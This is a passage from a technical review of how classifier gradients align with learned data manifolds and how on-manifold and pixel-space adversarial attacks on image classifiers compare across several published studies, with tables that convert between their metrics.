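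One of Osada's tests uses a funnel that narrows from a wide skirt into a thin stick, with no clear boundary between them and a little noise added. Osada assigns the skirt dimension 3 and the stick dimension 1, and lets the value change smoothly in between, so some points have a "true" dimension such as 1.7. These values depend on the radii chosen as thresholds. A hard projector's rank is a whole number, so it can't represent these fractional dimensions, but the partial weights of the denoiser's Jacobian can.

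### Correct counts and wrong directions

A model can estimate k correctly and still get the tangent directions wrong. For example, if the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane, then k = 1. A projector onto the vertical direction also has rank 1, but it splits a classifier gradient of (3, 4) into a tangent part of length 4 and a normal part of length 3, when the true lengths are 3 and 4.

The same happens in any number of dimensions. Rotating a matrix leaves its eigenvalues and trace unchanged, and rotating all the stacked scores leaves their singular values unchanged. So LHSD, the trace in FLIPD and the normal-bundle estimator would give the same count even if the network had learned a rotated version of the tangent space at an input.

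When k is known, the denoising loss can reveal some of these errors. The average loss equals its minimum plus the average squared difference between the network's noise predictions and the ideal ones. On an infinitely thin artificial manifold at low noise, the minimum is about k, so the excess over k measures how inaccurate the predictions are. For photographs the minimum is unknown, so a loss of 80 might come from an ideal network on 80-dimensional data or from a poor one on 50-dimensional data. Even when the excess is small, the estimated tangent directions can be wrong, because they depend on the derivatives of the predictions and a small excess limits only the errors in the predictions.

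Osada's benchmark evaluates only the estimated number of dimensions. Its flat and curved manifolds come from known formulas, so researchers could also compute the true tangent space at each test point and measure the angles between it and the estimated one.

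## What have learned tangent spaces shown about classifier gradients?

An image classifier with standard training has a gradient that lies mostly off the learned manifold, though usually slightly less so than a random vector. Training the classifier to resist small perturbations raises the tangent fraction. The main evidence comes from three studies that took tangent spaces from autoencoders, but their designs differ, so their numbers need converting before they can be compared.

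### Two ways to build a dataset with tangent spaces

Bordt and colleagues studied heat maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its influence on a classifier's output. Many are computed from the classifier's gradient, and these often look like noise. The researchers hypothesized that maps with a larger tangent fraction are more structured and explanatory, and they built datasets in two ways to test this.

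In the generative design, the classifier under study learns from new images that a VAE's decoder produces from random Gaussian codes. An auxiliary classifier labels these images. Bordt and colleagues trained it to reproduce the original labels from the VAE's codes and reconstructions. They used this design to make MNIST32, a set of 32 × 32 digits, and the auxiliary classifier matched 96% of the original labels. They kept each new digit with a probability equal to the square of the auxiliary classifier's confidence, which removed most of the ambiguous shapes. The classifier under study, a small convolutional network, had a test accuracy above 99%. They then added an upsampling layer to the decoder to produce MNIST256, an enlarged version of the same digits.

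The reconstructive design passes real images through an autoencoder and trains the classifier on the reconstructions, with the original labels. Bordt and colleagues used it for handwritten characters in 60 classes (EMNIST128), CIFAR-10, chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and retina photographs with and without diabetic damage. Like the generated digits, the reconstructions lie exactly on the decoder's surface, but that surface may have more dimensions than the data, as with the long codes discussed earlier. The generative design avoids this problem because its Gaussian codes fill the whole code space.

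### Reading a tangent fraction of 0.31

Bordt and colleagues computed the tangent fraction of the predicted class's logit gradient at each test image. On MNIST32, the mean was 0.31, compared with a chance level of 0.1, and it was 0.68 after adversarial training. The table converts these means into shares of squared length and into a ratio of per-direction averages, using k = 10 and D = 1,024.

| Vector on MNIST32 | Tangent fraction | Tangent share | Squared length per tangent direction ÷ per normal direction |
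|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% | 1 |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 | 10% | 11 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% | 87 |

For the standard network, about 10% of the gradient's squared length lies in the ten tangent directions and about 90% in the 1,014 normal ones. The average tangent direction, however, has about 11 times the squared length of the average normal direction, or 3.3 times the length. Even for the adversarially trained network, slightly more than half of the gradient's squared length lies in the normal directions.

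These shares are slightly too low, because squaring a mean gives less than averaging the squares. If the fractions varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the standard network's mean share would be 12% instead of 10%.

The gradient's large component normal to the decoder's surface is partly a result of the experiment's design. Every training digit lay exactly on that surface, so the labels did not train the network either to respond to changes normal to it or to ignore them. Real digits scatter around any smooth surface, so training on them pushes a network somewhat toward ignoring such changes.

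Bordt and colleagues report that the mean fraction was significantly above chance on all six datasets. For the X-rays, this depends on the doubtful chance level described earlier. The axis in their plot of the X-ray fractions runs from 0.15 to 0.40, so if the chance level is 0.35 rather than 0.20, most of those fractions may be at or below chance.

### Heat maps and human judgement

Three common methods modify the gradient to get a cleaner heat map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient entry by the value of the corresponding pixel. On MNIST32, Input × Gradient had a mean tangent fraction of 0.40.

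Bordt and colleagues state that all three methods improved on the raw gradient on every dataset, but they also write that SmoothGrad did not on MNIST32. They repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times, retraining the autoencoder, resampling the digits and retraining the classifier. The methods ranked in the same order in nine runs, and in the tenth none seemed to improve on the gradient.

Thirty students then compared pairs of images without being told about tangent spaces. They could also answer that the two images were similar.

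| Comparison | Number of decisions | Chose the lower fraction | Chose the higher fraction | Mean fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: which map highlights the object better? | 300 | 36 | 217 | 0.27 and 0.43 |
| MNIST32: normal part or tangent part more structured? | 600 | 0 | 580 | 0 and 1 |
| MNIST32: which of two maps is more structured? | 600 | 143 | 315 | 0.32 and 0.38 |

We can learn little about the classifier from the 580-to-0 result, because even the tangent part of pure noise looks structured. The tangent part of any vector is a combination of the decoder's derivatives, which look like changes to a digit. Bordt and colleagues similarly point out that random vectors drawn from the tangent space look structured but have no connection to the classifier. They conclude that a high tangent fraction can be necessary for a good explanation but can't be sufficient.

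The third comparison is more informative because it involves complete heat maps, and the preference there was weaker. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the better maps came from Input × Gradient, which includes the image's pixel values in the map. This may have helped participants recognise the object regardless of the tangent fraction. The significance tests also count every decision, although the CIFAR-10 decisions came from only 30 people and 15 image pairs. In the shorter 2023 version of the paper, Bordt and colleagues claimed only that tangent alignment makes heat maps "perceptually-aligned".

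Bordt and colleagues also used the tangent space to rank pixels, scoring each pixel by the tangent fraction of a change in that pixel alone. They tested the ranking with a benchmark that removes the highest-ranked pixels, retrains the classifier and measures the loss of accuracy. On MNIST32, the ranking identified important pixels better than any of the heat maps, even though it does not use the classifier. This works because almost everything that varies in a digit image is relevant to the label. They point out that the ranking fails when an image contains a second, irrelevant object.

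### How alignment changes during training

Bordt and colleagues tracked the tangent fraction throughout training on MNIST32. It was at the chance level at initialisation, rose quickly in the early steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall.

Training on random labels also raised the fraction, so the network must pick up some of the manifold's geometry from the images alone. A linear classifier suggests how, because each training step adds a multiple of a training image to its weights, whatever the label. The changes in the weights therefore always lie in the space that the images span. This also explains why standard training leaves normal sensitivity in place. If all the images lie in a flat subspace, training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to it, which keeps its random initial value. Deep networks on curved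 manifolds are more complicated, but a similar effect probably contributes to the 90% normal share.

### Perfect accuracy without alignment

Bordt and colleagues proved that high accuracy doesn't guarantee well-aligned gradients. In their two-dimensional example, the data lie along the outline of a square with slightly rounded corners. The label depends on whether a point is in the left or right half, with a small gap between the halves. The classifier with the widest margin uses only the horizontal coordinate and classifies every point correctly.

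The classifier's gradient is horizontal everywhere. It runs along the top and bottom edges of the square, where the tangent fraction is 1, and is perpendicular to the left and right edges, where the fraction is 0. About half of the data lie on each pair of edges. The general theorem gives a similar closed curve in every dimension above one. The classifier in the theorem is the maximum-margin solution for an infinitely wide two-layer network. Earlier theory connects this solution to ordinary gradient training, and a simulation with a two-layer network behaved the same way.

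The theorem proves that misalignment can coexist with perfect accuracy, but it doesn't show how often this happens with images. The square also shows one cause of the gradient's normal part. The classifier uses the horizontal direction to separate the classes on the horizontal edges, and it stays sensitive to that direction on the vertical edges, where it points off the manifold. A network that reuses a feature across a curved manifold will have a normal part in its gradient wherever that feature points off the surface.

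### Would an ideal classifier have a tangent gradient?

An ideal classifier would know the exact probability of each class at every input. For class y, the gradient of its log probability is

∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j).

The first term on the right is the score of class y, and the sum is the average score of all classes, weighted by their probabilities at x. As explained earlier, scores near a thin surface point mostly in the normal directions. But if every class lies on the same surface with the same scatter around it, the normal part is the same in every score, so the subtraction removes it and leaves only the tangent part. Bordt and colleagues derived a result of this kind, assuming that each class's density at a point equals its density at the nearest point on the surface times a factor that depends only on the distance from the surface and is the same for all classes.

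Srinivas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the ideal classifier by treating the class scores as tangent by definition. The conclusion can fail when the classes do not share a surface. Suppose class A lies along a horizontal line in the plane and class B along a parallel line one unit above it, with Gaussian scatter of standard deviation σ around each. The gradient of the log odds of A against B is then vertical, with length 1/σ², at every point. The ideal classifier has a tangent fraction of zero because a step along either line does not change the odds.

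The ten digits in MNIST32 share one decoder surface by construction. For photographs, there is evidence that different classes lie on separate manifolds, so it's doubtful that they share a surface. A low tangent fraction on photographs may therefore come partly from directions that separate the classes, and isn't necessarily a sign of a defect in the network.

### Three regimes of robustness

We can't tell from Bordt and colleagues' fractions whether adversarial training strengthens the tangent part or weakens the normal part. Srinivas and colleagues measured the two parts separately. They trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with several methods that reduce sensitivity, including a penalty on the squared gradient, training on noisy images, and adversarial training. They used each method at many strengths, with ten random seeds.

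The tangent spaces came from an autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers. At each image, Srinivas and colleagues drew a random noise vector, kept either its tangent or its normal part, and added it to the image as a perturbation of a fixed length. They then measured how far the vector of class probabilities moved. The results fell into three regimes:

- With little or no regularisation, the networks responded more to normal perturbations than to tangent ones. Srinivas and colleagues call this weak robustness.
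- With more regularisation, the response to normal perturbations fell steadily while the response to tangent ones stayed about the same. The normal response eventually dropped below the tangent one, at little cost in accuracy. They call this Bayes-aligned robustness, after the ideal (Bayes optimal) classifier.
- With still more regularisation, the tangent response also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it. They call this excessive robustness.

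In the middle regime, the tangent share rises because the normal part shrinks. Srinivas and colleagues explain that a penalty on ‖g‖² treats all directions alike, but the classification loss depends only on the network's behaviour at the data. Reducing the tangent part makes the classes harder to tell apart, while reducing the normal part seems not to increase the loss. The square example shows a limit of this argument, since a network can't always reduce its normal sensitivity in one place without reducing its tangent sensitivity elsewhere. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that robust training produces this effect.

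### What equal-length perturbations measure

Because the perturbations had equal lengths, the two responses compare averages per direction, and not the totals in Srinivas and colleagues' definition of relative off-manifold robustness. For small perturbations and a single output, one can convert the ratio of responses into a tangent share, using k = 128 and D = 3,072:

| Tangent response ÷ normal response, at equal length | Tangent share | Tangent fraction |
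|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 52% | 0.72 |
| 15 | 91% | 0.95 |

If a network responds equally, per direction, to tangent and normal perturbations, its gradient is no better aligned with the tangent space than a random vector. If the normal response is only slightly smaller, the network is more robust per direction off the manifold than on it, but about 95% of the gradient's squared length is still normal. The gradient is nearly tangent only when the normal response is very small.

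Later work sometimes relies on a stronger reading of the result. Zaher and colleagues, who use adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distances between images, cite it as showing that the gradients of such networks are forced to lie approximately in the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues measured tangent and normal responses on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they compared gradients only with a diffusion model's score.

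The result for unregularised networks also seems to conflict with Bordt and colleagues' results. A network that responds more to normal than to tangent perturbations of equal length has a tangent fraction below chance, whereas the CIFAR-10 gradients in the user study averaged 0.27, above their chance level of 0.22. The training images may explain the difference. Bordt and colleagues trained on reconstructions, which lacked the fine detail that the autoencoder could not represent. Srinivas and colleagues describe no such step, so their networks probably learned from the original photographs. If fine textures helped to identify the classes, the networks would have become sensitive to them, and most of that sensitivity would fall outside a 128-dimensional tangent space and count as off-manifold. The two studies also used different networks and autoencoders, and Srinivas and colleagues measured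 class probabilities under finite perturbations, whereas Bordt and colleagues differentiated logits.

### The data manifold and the signal manifold

Srinivas and colleagues define the signal manifold using a mask that divides each image's pixels into a signal and a distractor. The distractor has the same distribution for every class, such as the background in cat and dog photographs taken in the same variety of places. The mask keeps as few pixels as possible, and those pixels are the signal. The signal manifold contains only the variation in the signal.

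In the formula for the ideal classifier, the distractor contributes the same amount to the score of every class, so the subtraction cancels it and the ideal gradient is zero on the distractor's pixels. The gradient therefore lies in a smaller space than the tangent space of the whole data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

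One experiment tested whether robust networks ignore distractors, using 56 × 28 pixel images that each contained an MNIST digit and the letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit. Noise was added to only the digit or only the letter. A standard ResNet18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained one. This experiment needs no generative model, because the letter's position is known. But it compares regions of the image and doesn't separate tangent from normal directions, since random noise on the digit is also mostly off-manifold.

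Dividing an image into signal and distractor isn't always useful. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is signal and the background is constant. In a large dataset with varied classes, the background often correlates with the label, and no mask yields a distractor that is independent of the label. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that subspaces might work better than pixel masks but leave this to future work. Until someone can estimate the signal manifold for photographs, the measured tangent part of a gradient includes sensitivity to realistic changes that are irrelevant to the label.

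### Faces and the Stable Diffusion autoencoder

Peng and colleagues measured alignment on 64 × 64 celebrity face photographs, using tangent spaces from the Stable Diffusion autoencoder. Because the tangent spaces take a lot of storage, they used about 2,700 training images of 100 people. Standard versions of two networks, VGG16 and FaceNet, had tangent fractions of about 0.15 and 0.18, compared with a chance level of 0.14.

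They then fine-tuned the networks with a loss that rewards a high tangent fraction alongside correct classification. FaceNet's fraction rose while its accuracy fell:

| FaceNet model | Tangent fraction | Tangent share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 3% | 96.5% |
| Fine-tuned, model A | 0.253 | 6% | 94.9% |
| Fine-tuned, model B | 0.339 | 11% | 93.8% |
| Fine-tuned, model C | 0.406 | 16% | 91.8% |

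VGG16 and a third network, IR152, showed the same trade-off. Peng and colleagues also compared checkpoints from VGG16's ordinary training on 1,000 people. The tangent fraction stayed fairly steady while test accuracy varied, which fits Bordt and colleagues' theorem that accuracy does not imply alignment.

The fine-tuning method was justified with a false inequality, which weakens its results. To save computation, Peng and colleagues rewarded the tangent fraction of the sum of all the classes' logit gradients instead of the average tangent fraction of the separate gradients. They argued that the fraction of the sum is never greater than the average when all the gradients have equal length, but their proof reverses the direction of one step. Suppose the tangent direction is the first axis and two logits have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each gradient has a tangent fraction of 0.45, but their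 sum, (2, 0), has a tangent fraction of 1.

The sum of the logits is also a poor guide to the network's decisions. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the gradient of the sum but not the class probabilities, so the network can raise this fraction without changing how it tells people apart. If the reported fractions use the summed gradient, as the training algorithm does, they may overstate the change in the gradients that decide the class. Bordt and colleagues' figures have the same ambiguity, because adding a common function also changes the gradient of a single logit. It doesn't change the gradient of the difference between two logits.

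A separate measurement suggests that the fine-tuning affected more than the sum. Peng and colleagues computed loss gradients at synthetic faces from StyleGAN and took the tangent spaces from the same generator. The fractions were clearly higher for model B than for the standard FaceNet.

In similar measurements on other standard networks, the fraction of the loss gradient that lay in the learned tangent space was only slightly above chance, which was 0.09 for a GAN with 100 latent dimensions and 0.058 for a StyleGAN with 512. Averaging each gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image raised the fraction, as SmoothGrad did in most of Bordt and colleagues' datasets. Averaging over 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies raised it too.

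For comparison across studies, the next table applies the conversion used for MNIST32 to the standard networks. The CIFAR-10 figure is the average from Bordt and colleagues' user study.

| Data and network | k | D | Chance level | Tangent fraction | Squared length per tangent direction ÷ per normal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32, small network | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
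| Faces, FaceNet | 256 | 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.175 | 1.5 |
| Faces, VGG16 | 256 | 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 1.1 |

The strong preference for tangent directions appears only on MNIST32, the one dataset in the table whose manifold is known. The preference is weak on photographs. This could be a real difference between digits and photographs, or it could come from the longer codes, if responding to their extra directions doesn't help the classifier.

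### Measurements with other estimates of the manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) examined adversarial perturbations, the small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The researchers projected each perturbation onto a local estimate of the image manifold and calculated how much of its effect came from the tangent part. This share was tiny in all three of their settings. The gradient split predicts something similar. For a small step along the gradient g, the tangent part of the step contributes a fraction ‖Pg‖²/‖g‖² of the change in output. This fraction is only 10% for the standard network on MNIST32 and 2 to 3% for the face classifiers.

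*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares dimensions instead of gradients. For a wide residual network with 94.8% accuracy, the researchers estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that the network assigns to each class. These sets had far more dimensions than the sets of natural images in the same classes, which had about 10 by one of the paper's two measures. High accuracy on real images therefore puts little constraint on how the network responds to changes in the many directions that lead away from them.

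*Persistent Classification* (2024) describes a split that needs no generative model. The researchers computed principal components of the dataset, projected the gradient onto them, and reported the gradient's length divided by the length of its projection, the inverse of the tangent fraction. This is easy to compute, but it uses the same principal components for every image, although tangent directions vary between images. On the outline of the square, for example, two components span the whole plane, so every gradient would count as fully on-manifold.

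### Diffusion scores and classifier gradients

No published study appears to have split a trained classifier's gradient using normal directions from a diffusion model's score. Srinivas and colleagues had both a diffusion model and a set of classifiers, but they only compared the score with the gradients as images. They computed the score at noise levels of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, which they chose for the score's visual quality, and measured its similarity to each classifier's gradient with LPIPS.

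The LPIPS similarity between classifier gradients and score vectors rose and then fell as robustness increased, peaking at an intermediate level. On CIFAR-10, it peaked in the Bayes-aligned regime. This supports the idea that the gradients of moderately robust classifiers resemble the gradient of a data density. But a single score vector at an image doesn't define a tangent space, and LPIPS measures visual resemblance, so this comparison can't show how much of a gradient lies on the manifold.

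Other researchers have applied the split inside diffusion models. *Be Tangential to Manifold* divides the eigenvectors of the score's Jacobian into tangent and normal groups to find paths through the model's space of noisy images. *TCFG* (2025) applies the distinction to classifier-free guidance, which steers a diffusion model towards a class by using the difference between its scores with and without the class label. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of the log probability of the class, so it acts as the gradient of an implicit classifier. Because that classifier is part of the diffusion model, errors in the model's scores affect both the gradient and the directions used to split it, whereas the gradient of a separately trained classifier would not share those errors.

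## What happens when inputs are moved along a generator's learned manifold?

Gradients describe infinitely small changes. A classifier with a small gradient at one image can still misclassify a realistic image a short distance away, so researchers also move inputs by finite amounts along a learned manifold and look for errors:

1. Encode the input x as a latent code z.
2. Add a small change ζ to the code and decode the result, which gives the image G(z + ζ).
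3. Adjust ζ by gradient ascent to raise the classifier's loss for the label y, keeping every entry of ζ between −η and η.
4. Stop when the predicted class changes, or after a fixed number of steps.

This path follows the curved surface, while a step along a gradient's tangent part moves in a straight line. On the parabola used earlier, moving the code from 1 to 1.5 gives the point (1.5, 2.25), which is on the curve. A tangent step of the same width ends at (1.5, 2), below the curve.

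The result is also a worst case, not an average. If η is a small limit on the length of ζ, the loss can change by at most about η times the length of the latent gradient. A random ζ of the same length typically changes the loss by only 1/√k as much, where k is the number of latent dimensions, or about a third when k is ten. The search may miss the true worst case, so it can only underestimate the worst-case loss.

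The bound η is in latent units, so its meaning, like the size of the latent gradient, depends on the decoder's scale. With the parabola's rescaled code, the same bound allows a change in z ten times as large.

A wrong prediction on the decoded image doesn't always mean the classifier made a mistake on a realistic input, because the image's true class may have changed or the decoder may have produced something unlike any real image.

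### On-manifold errors in letters, clothes and faces

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared these latent attacks with ordinary pixel attacks on EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (faces, classified as male or female). They represented the manifold with a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose decoder is also trained to fool a GAN's discriminator, which makes its images sharper.

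They also built FONTS, a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated in 28 × 28 pixel images, so D = 784. The program that draws the letters is differentiable, so it serves as an exact decoder. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so k = 6.

The pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the latent attack could change each latent number by the same amount. The VAE-GANs' codes have ten numbers with a standard Gaussian distribution, so for them the latent limit is 0.3 standard deviations per number.

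Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors in all four datasets, but these were much harder to obtain than pixel-attack errors. They plot the success rates without listing them, but the number of examples in their distance measurements gives an idea of the gap. For EMNIST, they measured 3,837 successful pixel attacks from 1,000 test images and 667 successful latent attacks from 2,500. If both counts come from the same networks and include every success, the pixel attack succeeded about 14 times as often per image.

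The two kinds of error also look different. Pixel attacks added what resembled random noise, while latent attacks removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

To measure how far the pixel attacks moved images off the manifold, Stutz and colleagues searched FONTS for the letter image closest to each attacked one. The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation. They found the same for EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold by the subspace through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

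They conclude that pixel attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles, but a random perturbation would too. With k = 6 and D = 784, the part of a random vector normal to the manifold has on average about 99.6% of the vector's length, and with k = 50 it has about 97%. The distances therefore show that adversarial images lie off the manifold, but they aren't evidence that networks are especially sensitive in normal directions.

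Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for such a preference. If training makes the loss constant along the manifold near an input, the gradient of the loss at that input is perpendicular to the manifold. The assumption fails wherever a latent attack succeeds nearby, because the loss must rise along the manifold between the input and the error.

### How on-manifold errors relate to test error

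Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially the same as generalisation, because a realistic image that the network misclassifies could have appeared in the test set as an ordinary error. They tested this by training five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell together. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks.

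The link between lower test error and fewer successful latent attacks was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to decoded images that weren't close enough to real errors. The link also held on CelebA, but most of the resulting images were not very realistic. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their on-manifold examples are not always strictly on the true manifold, and point to an irregular letter "A" that a VAE-GAN produced.

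Training on latent attacks lowered test error considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images, and it still helped when a VAE-GAN replaced the exact decoder. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Training on attacks that shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the real images restored the benefit on both datasets, so the VAE-GANs probably caused the drop.

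Test error is an average over images, while a latent attack searches for the worst image in a neighbourhood. A network can make few errors overall and still have one near many of its inputs. More training data lowers both test error and error under latent attack, so the two can be correlated without being the same quantity.

### When a move changes the true label

A latent attack can raise the loss for the original label either by finding an image that the network misclassifies or by turning the image into a real member of another class. If the attack turns a 5 into a 6 and the network outputs "6", the network is correct, but an evaluation that keeps the original label counts this as an error.

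Suppose, in an invented example, that 30 of 100 attacked images truly change class and the network assigns all 30 to their new class, but it misclassifies five of the other 70. If nobody checks whether the true classes changed, the attack's success rate is 35%, although the network made only five mistakes. The same images would give a 30% success rate even against a perfect classifier. The attack favours images that change class because an accurate classifier's loss, measured against the original label, rises steeply as an image turns into another class.

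Stutz and colleagues count an on-manifold example as adversarial only if the original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so they used class-specific decoders and assumed that a decoder trained only on 5s produces only 5s.

They also tested a single VAE-GAN for all classes, without this safeguard. Even with the bound lowered from 0.3 to 0.1, some attacked EMNIST images changed class. Training on such attacks slightly increased test error on both FONTS and EMNIST, because the network was learning from mislabeled images.

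Class-specific decoders don't fully solve the problem. A decoder for 7s can generate a 7 that looks exactly like a 1, and whether 7 is still the most probable label depends on how often each class produces that shape. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that treating each class as a separate manifold removes the true class boundary from the latent space, which makes it impossible to measure how close an error is to that boundary.

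### Recomputing the label after each move

Kindermans and Staats built Squiggles, a dataset in which a program can compute the true label of any image. Each 60 × 60 image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they analysed, 1,200 latent numbers determine 100 points in the plane, which the program uses to draw the image and check for crossings. Every step from the latent numbers to the image is differentiable, so an attack can move through the latent space, and the program can then recompute the label.

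The image depends on the code only through the points' 200 coordinates, so the image manifold has at most 200 dimensions, even though the code has more. This is an extreme case of the rank problem described earlier, in which many latent directions leave the image unchanged.

They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million curves, showing each curve only once. They then attacked it with latent changes of nine lengths, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The table gives its accuracy against the recomputed labels under the most effective latent attack, and its accuracy under a pixel attack that is very hard to see.

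| Attack | Length of the change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.75% |
| Latent attack | 0.075 in latent units | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack | 0.15 in pixel units | 12.86% |

The latent and pixel lengths are not comparable because they are in different units. This matters less than in other studies, because Kindermans and Staats tried a wide range of latent lengths and none caused many errors. The latent attack increased the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, so the worst case was about four times the average. Longer moves caused fewer errors, because they often carried a curve across the true boundary to where it was easy to classify again. If the labels had not been checked, these correct answers would have counted as errors.

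The remaining mistakes were mostly on hard images. Kindermans and Staats estimated each curve's distance from the true class boundary by moving its code until the recomputed label changed. They chose the direction with a second network trained on differently generated curves, to make the estimate less likely to share the first network's errors. Of the ordinary curves, 6% were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the test errors. The latent-attack errors were closer to the boundary than ordinary curves but further from it than test errors.

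The attack may have missed some errors. The label is not a differentiable function of the code, so gradient ascent could not take it into account, and some moves ended in the other class. A search that avoided label changes might find more errors.

Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on images with added Gaussian noise, which raised its accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The perturbations that still fooled it were concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve. But when they split a perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold components, most of its effect came from the off-manifold part, so a perturbation can look meaningful and still work mainly by leaving the manifold.

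### Restricting perturbations to a local tangent space

A different approach keeps the perturbation in pixel space and restricts its direction. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* trained autoencoders on MNIST, two classes of CIFAR-10 and two classes of ImageNet, then estimated a local tangent space at each image by finite differences.

The tangent part of a pixel attack accounted for 8% of its effect on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The researchers then ran new attacks in which they projected every gradient step onto either the tangent space or the normal space before taking it. The table gives the average length of the perturbation needed to change the prediction. The lengths for the unrestricted attack follow from the published percentages, and the last column is √(D/k).

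| Dataset | k | Unrestricted attack | Tangent attack | Tangent ÷ unrestricted | Same ratio for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 0.15 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks restricted to normal directions needed perturbations only 1 to 3% longer than unrestricted attacks. This may not show that networks resist realistic changes, because the last column suggests a simpler explanation. If a classifier is roughly linear between an image and its decision boundary, the length of the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is proportional to 1/‖g‖, or to 1/‖Pg‖ if the perturbation must stay in the tangent space. The tangent-space perturbation is therefore longer by a factor equal to the inverse of the tangent fraction. This factor is large for any gradient when k is much smaller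 than D.

The other results fit this explanation. The ratios in the table imply tangent fractions of 0.27, 0.16 and 0.18, and the ordinary pixel attacks had 0.27, 0.18 and 0.18 of their length in the tangent space. The implied fractions also predict that attacks in normal directions need to be 4%, 1% and 2% longer than unrestricted ones, and they were 3%, 1% and 2% longer. The gradient points along the manifold more than a random vector does on MNIST, slightly more on ImageNet, and slightly less on CIFAR-10, as in the unregularised CIFAR-10 networks of Srinivas and colleagues.

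The tangent attacks made visible changes, such as shortening a plane's wings and recolouring it to resemble a bird. These changes are weak evidence about the classifier, since even noise looks structured when projected onto the tangent space. The tangent spaces are also uncertain, because the researchers computed them at the autoencoder's reconstruction but applied them at the original image. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance between the image and its reconstruction was larger than the unrestricted perturbation.

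### Comparing generators with principal components

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, concluded that on-manifold attacks are powerful, contrary to the Squiggles study. They attacked classifiers through class-conditional VAEs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and through StyleGAN for ImageNet. For the three datasets in that order, the latent bounds were 1, 0.1 and 0.02, and the pixel bounds were 0.3, 8/255 and 4/255. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

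| Dataset and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, pixel-adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, latent-adversarial | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, pixel-adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

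Against networks with standard training, the latent attack was more successful than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10. Against networks trained to resist pixel attacks, it was far more successful on all three datasets. Each kind of adversarial training therefore gave little protection against the other kind of attack.

Xiao and colleagues explain this with a model in which the data are Gaussian and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. For a perturbation of fixed length, this loss rises fastest in the directions where the data vary least, so pixel attacks perturb images in those directions. Adversarial training then corrects the network's behaviour in those directions but not in the high-variance ones. Consistent with this, adversarial images for pixel-trained networks had extra variance in the directions where real images vary least, while those for latent-trained networks had it in the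 directions where real images vary most.

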